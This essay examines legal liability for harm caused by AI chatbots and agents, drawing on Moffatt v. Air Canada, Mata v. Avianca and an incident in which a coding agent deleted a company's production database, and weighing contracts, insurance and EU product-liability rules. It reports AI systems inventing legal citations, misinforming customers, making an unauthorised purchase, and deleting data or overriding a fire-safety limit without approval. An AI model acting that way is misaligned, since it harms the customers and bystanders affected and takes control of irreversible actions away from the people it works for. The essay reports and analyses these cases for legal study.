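### A chatbot's promise to a customer

An AI system sometimes makes promises to the deployer's customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early ruling on whether a company has to pay when its chatbot misinforms a customer.

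Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months asking for a partial refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

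Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The case is best known for the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which was the tribunal's own description of what this argument implied. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers should not have to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

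The reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is persuasive, but the ruling has little authority. The tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked and never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company that prepared more carefully might do better. In a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place nearly three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was probably much simpler than a modern agent. Moffatt was also a customer, which made it easy to find that the airline owed a duty of care.

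### People who are supposed to check

A lawyer has a much weaker excuse than an airline passenger for trusting a chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two New York lawyers and their firm over a brief containing citations ChatGPT had invented. He ordered them to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge the brief had falsely named as the author of an opinion, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

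Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* accepts that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool, as they may use junior colleagues and legal databases, but they remain responsible for the accuracy of their filings. One of the sanctioned lawyers had not understood that ChatGPT could make up cases. Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT* reports that the judge would not have sanctioned the lawyers if they had admitted the problem immediately. He found that they had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and making misleading statements.

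The penalty was therefore more for the cover-up than for the original mistake. A client who lost money because of invented cases could still sue the lawyers for malpractice, which requires only carelessness. Looking up a case takes minutes, and lawyers know how to do it, so a court would have little sympathy for a lawyer who didn't.

Many people have to supervise AI without that kind of training. Such a supervisor is a "human in the loop", someone involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that companies can use these people as a liability shield for a badly designed system. In Tschider's account, the company tells the customer in its manual to watch the system and correct its errors, and refers to the manual in its warranty or contract. When the system fails and the customer does not catch the error in time, the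 company blames the customer.

This can be unfair because the customer usually knows less about the system than anyone who built or sold it. People also tend to trust automated decisions too much, which makes them poor supervisors. Tschider borrows the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for such a person, "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame for the machine's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

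Tesla is Tschider's main example. Its manual told drivers to be ready to take over at any moment, even when using a feature called Full Self-Driving. She thought lawsuits over Autopilot were unlikely to succeed. The *Benavides* verdict a year later showed that this instruction protected Tesla less than she expected, though it still spared the company two-thirds of the compensatory damages.

Tschider would replace the current approach with a statute that gives the people who design, test and manage AI systems specific duties, enforced by a regulator and by private lawsuits. That would help where human supervision is mostly a formality. But a human check is sometimes the best safeguard available, as it was in *Mata*, and the law should not discourage companies from including one.

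A court could ask whether the person had the time, information and authority to prevent the error. An employee who must approve 400 refunds an hour has the authority but not the time. The man in version C had a clear warning and could have refused, though the agent did not tell him about any safer way to heat the workshop. IMDA's group suggested reserving human approval for significant decisions and monitoring routine ones automatically, which would make the person more likely to notice important problems.

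### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's coding agent destroyed the company's live customer database before anyone had a chance to approve the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud host Railway ran the servers that held the data.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the aftermath in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The day after the deletion was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had a record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the newer data after Crane wrote this, so the permanent loss was much smaller than he feared.

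Each of the four companies could have done something to prevent it.

| Company | What it could have done | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | Train the model to ask before deleting anything it was not told to delete | It did not choose the agent's tools or access |
| Cursor, the tool maker | Block destructive commands instead of relying on written rules | PocketOS had left a powerful access token within the agent's reach |
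| Railway, the cloud host | Delay deletions, so that customers could undo them | The command came with a valid token |
| PocketOS, the customer | Keep the token away from the agent, and keep a separate copy of its data | Nobody warned it what the token could do |

The case against Railway is strong because it already had a safer design. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted data through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. A program that sent the same command through Railway's API, the interface that software uses, deleted the data at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API. In federal court, PocketOS generally could not use that later change to prove carelessness, but it could point to the delay already in the dashboard. The delay would also have protected customers from ordinary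 human mistakes.

Crane says he created the token only to manage web addresses, and that every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower ones, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. If a narrower token was available, PocketOS bears some of the blame for not using it, though Railway's concession reduces that share.

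Critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. That defence is poor if PocketOS knew what the token could do, because a careful company does not leave a powerful key where an agent can read it, but better if PocketOS reasonably thought the token was harmless. PocketOS's failure to arrange for a recent backup elsewhere is harder to excuse. By Crane's own account, Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a storage volume also deleted its backups, though he considered the warning buried. Railway did turn out to have separate disaster backups.

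Cursor had advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands, and Crane says that a Cursor employee had acknowledged a serious bug in one of its safety modes four months earlier. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* reports that a coding agent from another company, Replit, deleted a customer's live database in 2025. By April 2026 all four companies had reason to expect this kind of accident.

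The evidence about the model itself is weaker. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. He treats this as a confession, but Live Science points out that such systems generate text from patterns, so the record of commands is better evidence.

### Caps, indemnities and acceptable-use terms

Crane said he had contacted lawyers. PocketOS was a customer of both Cursor and Railway, so any claim against them would begin with its contracts.

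Technology contracts commonly use three kinds of clause to move losses. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims, often including its legal costs. Acceptable-use terms list what the customer may not do with the product, and breaking them can trigger an indemnity.

In the business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, each developer agreed to defend its business customers against claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property. The customers agreed to defend the developer against certain claims arising from their own data or from prohibited uses. The terms limited most other liability between them to the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. For a small deployer, that limit could be a few hundred dollars, even if its agent caused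 a house fire.

Anthropic's usage policy at the time also required a qualified professional to review AI-generated advice in areas such as law and medicine before it reached the public. This precaution is sensible, but it illustrates Tschider's concern, because a deployer that skips the review breaches the contract and may have to cover the developer's losses. She finds that American courts rarely strike down liability limits unless they are too broad or unclear.

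The effect in the workshop fire case depends on who can pay. Suppose that in version B a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the deployer, 40 per cent on the developer and none on the man. The state applies joint and several liability, so the neighbour collects his $100,000 from the deployer if he can. The deployer has paid the developer $12,000 in fees over the past year.

| Contract between the companies | Deployer finally pays | Developer finally pays | Neighbour receives |
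|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant clause | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's liability to the deployer capped at a year's fees | $88,000 | $12,000 | $100,000 |
| Deployer fully indemnifies the developer | $100,000 | Nothing | $100,000 |
| The same indemnity, but the deployer is insolvent | Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The neighbour receives the same amount in every row because he never signed the contract. The clauses only determine how the companies share the cost afterwards. If the deployer is insolvent, its promise to indemnify the developer is worthless, and the developer still has to pay the neighbour. Under several liability, the neighbour would then collect only the developer's own $40,000, because of the state's payment rule and not the contract.

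The wording can change these figures. A cap might not cover a claim to recover another party's share of a judgment, and many American courts require very clear language before they make one company pay for another's negligence. IMDA says that in Singapore, the contracts around a transaction can influence whether a court finds a duty of care at all. An American court, by contrast, would be unlikely to let two companies agree between themselves that neither owed a duty of care to outsiders.

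PocketOS's customers, the rental companies, were in a worse position than the neighbour. Their contracts with PocketOS may have limited what they could recover from it. They could try to sue Cursor or Railway in tort, but they would face the same obstacle as the man in the Davos case, because they had lost only money.

A contract can also prevent a loss. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week while staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. A large buyer might get such a term, but a consumer usually has to accept whatever terms the seller offers. The working group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the whole risk reached the user, the party least able to assess it.

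### What insurance covers

Whether an injured person gets paid often depends on the defendant's insurance. American businesses usually carry general liability insurance, which covers accidental injuries and damage to other people's property. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, while a narrower one leaves injury and property damage covered. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, which would apply to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

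Other insurers see AI as a new market. Since 2025 the Canadian company Armilla has offered policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

A deployer whose policy contained Verisk's broad exclusion would probably have to pay the neighbour from its own funds, and a small company might not have $100,000. The developer should therefore care about the deployer's insurance as well as its promise to indemnify. PocketOS could have had a gap in its cover even without an AI exclusion, because standard general liability policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property. Businesses need separate cyber or professional cover for data losses.

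The man's home insurance would often cover the neighbour's claim against him if he had been careless, but not if he had meant to start the fire. The neighbour's insurer might pay for the repairs first and then sue the man and the companies to recover the money.

### The Singapore group's factors

Sometimes an agent causes harm although every company took reasonable care. IMDA's working group did not agree on who should pay then, but it proposed factors for deciding:

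- whether the companies clearly disclosed what the agent could do, what it could not do and how it was likely to fail
- how far their contracts and disclaimers shifted the risk, and whether the law should limit this
- whether anyone had insurance or another arrangement for sharing the loss
- whether those who bear the risk also receive the benefits
- whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent

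Most of these factors favour the man in version B. He would not have learned from a general notice in the terms of use that his agent could override a fire-safety limit. The companies earned money from the agent, and he reasonably relied on it to heat a room safely. But he did get a warm workshop, and he may have had better insurance than the deployer. The factors do not settle how much weight each point deserves, so two judges could apply them and reach different results.

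The group also discussed making the developer, the deployer and the company that built the agent strictly liable to victims. One of them would pay first and then recover the others' shares. Supporters said this would spare victims a technical dispute over what caused the harm. Critics objected that it would treat careful companies like careless ones, and that users might take less care if they knew somebody else would pay.

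The paper makes no recommendations. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as academics, officials and practising lawyers, so their lack of agreement on strict liability is not surprising. Some of the paper's smaller ideas would be easier to adopt, such as requiring companies to keep records, presuming certain facts in the victim's favour and setting up a quick, simple forum for consumers' AI disputes. Moffatt won in such a forum, without a lawyer and for C$125 in fees.

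## The economic case for charging each party

Economists who study tort law would approach the question that divided the Singapore group by asking which rule would prevent the most future harm, after accounting for the cost of prevention. On this view, the neighbour's compensation for the workshop fire matters mainly because it leads other companies and users to expect to pay for similar fires and to act accordingly.

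### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to charge a loss to the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, often called the cheapest cost avoider.

In version B, where the man asked only for a warm room, the deployer could probably have prevented the fire most easily, by locking the heater's limit with a small change to its software. The developer could have trained the model to respect safety limits, but couldn't have been sure the training would work with every device. The man could have stayed up all night to watch the heater. In version A, he could have prevented the fire simply by not ordering the override, but only if he knew what the limit was for. If he didn't, the deployer could have told him in a sentence.

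Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, uses Calabresi's idea to argue that product liability is a good fit for AI. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, she also thinks lawsuits would reveal safety information while regulators are still working on their rules.

### The Hand formula

After identifying the cheapest avoider, a court must still decide how much that party should have done. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party should take a precaution when the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

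The table applies the formula to an order to exceed the heater's limit. The figures are invented and build on the earlier comparison of designs, in which 10,000 such orders cause ten fires costing $140,000 each, and a confirmation step prevents six of the fires.

| Precaution | B | P | P × L | Is it due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks before exceeding the limit | $0.50 | 6 in 10,000 | $84 | Yes |
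| The agent asks before every small change of temperature | $0.50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.14 | No |
| The man sits up all night, and the agent has no confirmation step | $100 | 10 in 10,000 | $140 | Yes, if he knows the risk |
| The man sits up all night, and the agent has a confirmation step | $100 | 4 in 10,000 | $56 | No |

The last two rows show that what the man should do depends on what the deployer has done. A company's lawyer could use the third row to argue that he should have stayed awake, but he would need to make that $100 effort only because the deployer had left out a 50-cent step.

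Precautions can also fail. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes an experimental OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs. The reporter had logged the agent into his grocery account but had not authorised a purchase, and OpenAI had designed it to ask before doing anything irreversible. If the heater's confirmation step failed half the time, P × L would fall to $42, still far more than 50 cents.

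Juries seldom have figures like these, but they can look at what other companies do. Lawfare notes that courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards and industry practice as strong evidence of negligence.

### Keeping both sides careful

A confirmation step works only if the deployer builds it and the user reads it, so a good liability rule gives both of them a reason to take care. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares the incentives under the main rules. Companies have little reason to prevent harm if they never have to pay, and users have little reason to be careful if companies always pay for everything. Under negligence, a company can escape liability by taking due care, which leaves the user to guard against the remaining risk. Strict liability can also keep both careful if courts reduce the award when the user was at fault.

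The neighbour cannot do anything about the risk, so making him bear the loss prevents nothing. The man has a reason to be careful even if he is not liable for the neighbour's house, because his own property is also at risk. On the figures above, reading the warning takes 50 cents of his time and saves him an average of $24 in damage to his workshop. A user whose agent can harm only strangers, like the man who wanted a place in the gym class, does not have that reason to be careful.

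Strict liability also affects how often people do something risky, which economists call the activity level. Even with the confirmation step, four in every 10,000 overrides cause a fire. The average damage per override is $56, of which $16 falls on users and $40 on their neighbours. A user who would pay $30 for a warmer workshop will accept the $16 risk to his own property, although the total expected damage is greater than the benefit. If nobody was careless, the neighbours bear the $40 loss under negligence law. Under strict liability the deployer would have to pay it and would probably add it to the price of an override. The user would then decline the override, because it would cost more than the $30 it is worth to him.

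Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the same point with a driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier. Each extra mile puts pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the choice of route negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the scenery against that risk.

None of these incentives works well on someone who cannot pay. A user with $5,000 and no insurance can lose only $5,000, however much damage the fire does. That is a reason to charge the companies even when the user could have prevented the harm more cheaply, because the companies can respond by making the agent refuse the most dangerous orders.

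### A model in which the human has the last word

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), by economists at the University of Barcelona and Johns Hopkins University, presents a mathematical model of the choice between charging the person who uses AI and charging its developer. The economists consider professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, whom they call "operators".

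The operator chooses between a safe course, which is worth nothing to him, and a risky one worth V. If conditions turn out badly, the risky course damages his reputation and causes harm H to other people, where H is greater than V. Before choosing, he can ask an AI system for advice. The system has reliable information with probability p, and otherwise its advice is no better than a coin toss, so the advice is right with probability (1 + p)/2. The operator can pay to check the advice, which sometimes exposes a hallucination. The developer can spend money to raise p, but buyers cannot see whether it has done so.

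If the operator has to pay for the harm, he makes the best choices for society, because he weighs the whole gain against the whole loss and checks the AI's advice when checking is worthwhile. If the developer has to pay whenever the operator follows bad advice, the operator can use the AI to shift liability as well as to get information. He may then check too little and take too many risks. An operator who cares about his reputation may instead avoid the AI because he knows he won't bother to check its advice.

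A developer that does not have to pay for harm has no reason to make its system more accurate if buyers cannot see how accurate it is.

| Who pays | The operator's choices | The developer's investment in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The best for society | None |
| Developer | Distorted, often by too little checking | Some, but less than ideal |
| Developer, but only if the operator checked | Too much checking | Some, if it expects the operator to check |
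| Nobody | Distorted in the same way as when the developer pays | None |

If the developer and operator share the loss, as they might under comparative fault, a larger share for the operator improves his choices but reduces the developer's investment. De Chiara and colleagues find that charging the operator can be better overall only if it leads him to check the AI. Once the technology is accurate enough without further investment, charging the developer is always better. In their numerical example, that threshold is a starting reliability of about 65 per cent, at which the AI's advice is right about 83 per cent of the time.

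These results depend on buyers not knowing how accurate the system is. If they knew, they would pay more for a better one, and charging the operator would give both sides the right incentives. Public test results such as Gray Swan's therefore strengthen the case for charging users, if the tests measure what users need to know.

The model also assumes that the AI only recommends, that a person can check the advice before anything happens, and that whoever is liable can pay. Version C comes closest to meeting these assumptions, because the agent described the danger and the man decided. In version B, the agent overrode the limit while he slept. He never saw a recommendation, so the prospect of liability could not have made him check it. Charging the operator then loses its main advantage. The reasoning that favours charging a doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis therefore favours charging the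 companies when an agent acts alone.

There is an exception if the man could have supervised the agent but chose autonomous mode. Making him pay part of the neighbour's loss would give him a reason to leave confirmations on for dangerous jobs. This works only if he can tell which jobs are dangerous, and the deployer is better placed to know that. The model has no separate deployer, so it does not cover how the developer and deployer should divide their share of the bill.

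### People who chose the agent and people who did not

De Chiara and colleagues find that an operator who would suffer all the harm himself makes the same choices with or without a liability rule. Herbosch bases a wider scheme on a similar distinction between people who choose to rely on an agent and outsiders who never had the choice, such as a patient whose doctor uses AI without telling her or a cyclist hit by a partly automated car.

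Even developers cannot fully predict what their agents will do, so requiring them to tell users the truth is not enough. Fully informed users could protect themselves by picking suitable agents, supervising them as closely as the job required and no longer buying from developers whose agents performed badly. Because users cannot be fully informed, Herbosch would also make developers liable for users' losses, with a reduction when the user was careless. Courts should expect more care from users who had better information. For very complex products, such as autonomous vehicles, he thinks strict liability for the developer is probably best.

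Outsiders should be able to sue both the developer and whoever chose to use the agent. Herbosch calls the latter the "deployer" and includes ordinary drivers in the term. He would not make deployers strictly liable. A court should instead ask whether relying on the agent was reasonable, given what the developer had disclosed and how complex the system was.

In version B, this scheme would let the man recover most or all of his $40,000, because nobody had told him that the agent could override the limit. The neighbour could recover his $100,000 from the companies, and from the man only if the man had been careless. In version C, the warning would count against the man in both claims, as it does under ordinary comparative fault.

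A serious complication, according to Herbosch, is that AI can help people who never pay for it, as when automated cars make the roads safer for everyone else. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may build too little. Reducing its liability would leave injured outsiders with losses they could not have prevented, so he suggests that public subsidies or insurance schemes might cover some of the cost.

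### Strict liability or negligence for developers

Gabriel Weil would go further than Herbosch for the most advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing such AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already imposes strict liability for these activities because they can do great damage even when people take reasonable precautions.

Weil's argument is partly about activity levels. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he says that negligence law looks for a precaution the defendant should have added, so it cannot deal with harm from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In such cases, the important decision may have been to release the system at all.

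Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, replies that a jury can find that decision careless too. A drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take, even if it makes the drug well. He has found no case in which an AI developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, and he thinks that argument would invite punitive damages. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

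He is probably right about a model that a developer knew to be dangerous. His reply is less convincing for a useful product with a small risk that nobody knows how to remove. If a well-tested home-control agent started one fire in every million nights of use, a jury would be unlikely to call its sale careless, and the neighbour would get nothing unless strict liability applied.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers cannot charge for some of the benefits their models provide. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft, even though the same lessons helped many honest students. Similarly, if a developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer about safe doses of a common medicine to harm himself,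 the developer would train the model to refuse far too often.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, addresses this by proposing that governments subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not help with the medicine question, because the developer would still save money each time the model refused. Only a subsidy for particular answers would change that, and he doubts any government could run one.

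Under Weil's comparison with dynamite, strict liability would apply only to unusually dangerous AI, so it would not cover the programming lesson. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems abnormally dangerous, but one that finds weaknesses in software could help either an attacker or a defender. Courts also usually apply this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The American Law Institute's current rule also excludes activities in common use.

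A further problem is that strict liability may not deter a developer from risking a catastrophe. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion in damage but earns a larger profit. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it might escape liability by showing that it was careful. This is a good argument about extreme risks, but it doesn't apply to a $140,000 fire, which any large developer could pay for.

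### A malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence is harder for victims to prove, since the developer has most of the evidence and employs many of the experts. He proposes a malfunction rule based on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine under which a barrel falling from a warehouse window can be enough evidence that someone inside was careless.

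The rule would apply when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate tort if a person did it, or when it clearly violates people's legitimate expectations of safety. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence to some financial losses, so a customer could sue if a carelessly built sales agent defrauded her.

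An agent that overrides a fire-safety limit when someone asks for a warm room would probably qualify, so the neighbour in version B could reach a jury without paying an expert to explain the developer's methods. In version A, the agent did what the man told it. The neighbour might argue that a safe agent would have refused, but that argument is closer to an ordinary dispute about design.

The malfunction rule would remove much of the practical difference between negligence and strict liability in cases like version B. A developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful, which gives it a reason to be careful even when a disaster could bankrupt it.

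### One rule or several

The best way to divide liability may depend on the kind of AI. Ramakrishnan's worry about lost benefits is more serious for a general chatbot than for a home-control agent, because strangers lose almost nothing when the agent refuses to override a fire limit.

In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue on similar grounds for applying negligence, product liability, strict liability or a scheme designed by the legislature, depending on the use and the type of harm. They also think scholars have exaggerated the "black box" problem, the difficulty of finding out why an AI system did something. Liability often depends on whether the defendant behaved reasonably or the design was defective, and neither test requires the neighbour to reconstruct the agent's reasoning.

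But one agent may control a workshop's heating, answer a medical question and negotiate a contract on the same day, so its developer would have to plan and insure for the different liability rules for all these tasks. Abraham and Sharkey themselves leave open whether courts can apply such varied rules to what looks like a single technology.

In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) agrees that AI is too varied to apply strict liability to all of it, since an AI-equipped treadmill is much less dangerous than a demolition robot. He adds that no current theory of tort law can justify giving people harmed by AI a separate system.

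The choice of rule also depends on insurance. Ramakrishnan thinks that developers of general-purpose models would struggle to insure against every possible misuse. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect such worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that many existing policies already cover AI losses without mentioning them, and that cyber insurance also started small and grew into a $16.5 billion business in the United States. The AI exclusions that insurers began offering in 2026 weaken the point about existing policies, but could speed up the growth of separate AI policies.

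Even if cover is available, people may pay for it twice. The neighbour's home insurance already covers fire, and strict liability would add the cost of insuring the same house to the price of every home-control agent. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* warns that this extra cost could exceed the safety benefit and leave the people the rule is meant to protect worse off.

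### Dean Ball's doubts about tort law

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks the United States has already tried to make companies safer through lawsuits and failed. His *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) describes how Calabresi, the California judge Roger Traynor and others expanded liability in the mid-twentieth century, hoping to start a "race to the top" on safety.

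In Ball's account, lawyers instead went after whichever company had the most money. Malpractice insurance costs rose by 30 per cent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers left the market and towns removed diving boards from their pools. He calls the system a casino because a few victims win enormous sums while most get nothing. But he also says that nobody can know how many lives strict liability saved, so he has shown that the system was expensive but not that it failed.

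In the second essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The developer would give a florist generous protection and a hospital less, because the hospital's work is riskier. In return, developers would be shielded from tort claims. Ball also considers protecting companies that meet agreed safety standards.

The main weakness, as a reader's comment below the essay points out, is that an injured bystander has not agreed to any contract. Ball's contracts could promise to compensate bystanders, but the neighbour would have had no say in the amount and would lose his right to sue for more. The idea works better for the man's own $40,000, as long as he or his AI can really negotiate.

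Ball does not expect his contracts to handle catastrophes, and he thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent them, since managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. Ramakrishnan also wants regulators to act before a disaster happens. He fears that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their models' dangers and publishing what they find. Weil gives tort law a much larger role. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI rules partly because it could remove emerging forms of accountability without replacing them.

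### Disagreements about facts and about fairness

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers could measure how often users catch an agent's mistakes and whether developers remove useful features after losing a lawsuit. Insurers' prices will show whether Ramakrishnan or Sharkey and Abraham are right about insurance cover. Verdicts will show whether juries will call releasing a model careless, as Ramakrishnan expects and Weil doubts.

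The remaining $40 raises a question of fairness. On the invented figures, four fires still happen even when the deployer, the developer and the man have all taken every precaution that the Hand formula requires. Economists can predict how each rule would change the price and number of overrides, but those predictions can't settle whether it is fair for the neighbour to bear a loss from something that benefited other people.

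Weil's comparison with dynamite relies on the idea that people who create an unusual danger for their own purposes should pay for the damage. Henderson objects on grounds of equal treatment, since someone whose house burns down after a human caretaker's mistake has lost just as much. Ramakrishnan mostly leaves such questions aside, saying that both the law and ordinary moral thinking are divided between the two kinds of liability. But he accepts that courts may sometimes refuse to compensate a victim so that other people can keep the benefits of a valuable activity. This judgment concerns fairness as well as economics, and a neighbour whose house has burned down might reasonably reject it.

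A no-fault compensation fund, one of the options Haykel surveys, would cover the neighbour's loss. If taxpayers financed it, the people who benefit from AI would share the cost of accidents. But unless the fund charged companies more when their agents caused more fires, it would give the deployer no new reason to lock the heater's limit.

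## European and British rules

The European Union already imposes strict liability for defective products, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, extends it to software. In the workshop fire, the main difference from most American law is that the user's mistakes don't reduce what the companies owe the neighbour.

### When the new directive applies

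The directive covers products that reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 replaced the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The 1985 directive still governs older products. If the man's agent came on to the market in 2025, a fire in 2027 would probably fall under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive treats software as a product.

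A directive works through national laws, and many countries are late. The law firm Reed Smith's summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) noted on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

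If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay.

### Who can claim, and from whom

The directive covers software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes such an agent is not liable under it.

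Only individuals can claim, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim. Claimants can recover for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged property, and for lost or corrupted data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is data used for professional purposes. The man could therefore claim his $40,000 if he used the workshop at least partly for his hobby, but not if he used it only for business.

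These limits exclude several of the losses AI agents have already caused. PocketOS could not claim for its deleted database, because it is a company and the data was for professional use. The man who owed money for a Davos sponsorship could not claim either, because his loss was purely financial. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

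A business that puts its name on a product counts as its manufacturer. The deployer in the workshop fire would therefore be a manufacturer, and the developer would be the maker of a component, the model. Both can be liable for the whole loss. The developer can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the deployer's design, such as connecting a general-purpose model to a fire-safety control. If the developer is outside the EU, the neighbour can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If no liable company can pay, member states may set up compensation schemes, preferably without using public money.

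A shop that simply uses a bought-in agent is not a manufacturer, and nor is the man. Claims against them depend on national law.

### Foreseeable use and misuse

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, how it and any connected products may affect each other, and whether it can keep learning after release. They judge safety at the time the product left the manufacturer's control, so a company that can still send updates remains responsible for keeping the product safe.

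The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, extend foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as mistakes by someone who isn't concentrating. A user who presses "yes" out of habit fits that description. Under the recitals, a warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so in version C, where the agent warned of fire and the man confirmed, the deployer could not rely on the warning alone.

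In version A, where the man ordered the override, the company's best argument is that the agent was not defective. Some owners have good reasons to exceed a factory setting, and people may be entitled to expect a tool to follow their instructions. The neighbour would answer that the public, including the people next door, is entitled to expect that a sentence typed into an app cannot switch off a fire-safety limit. The neighbour's argument seems stronger, but a court could reject it without misreading the directive.

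### The user's fault and the neighbour's claim

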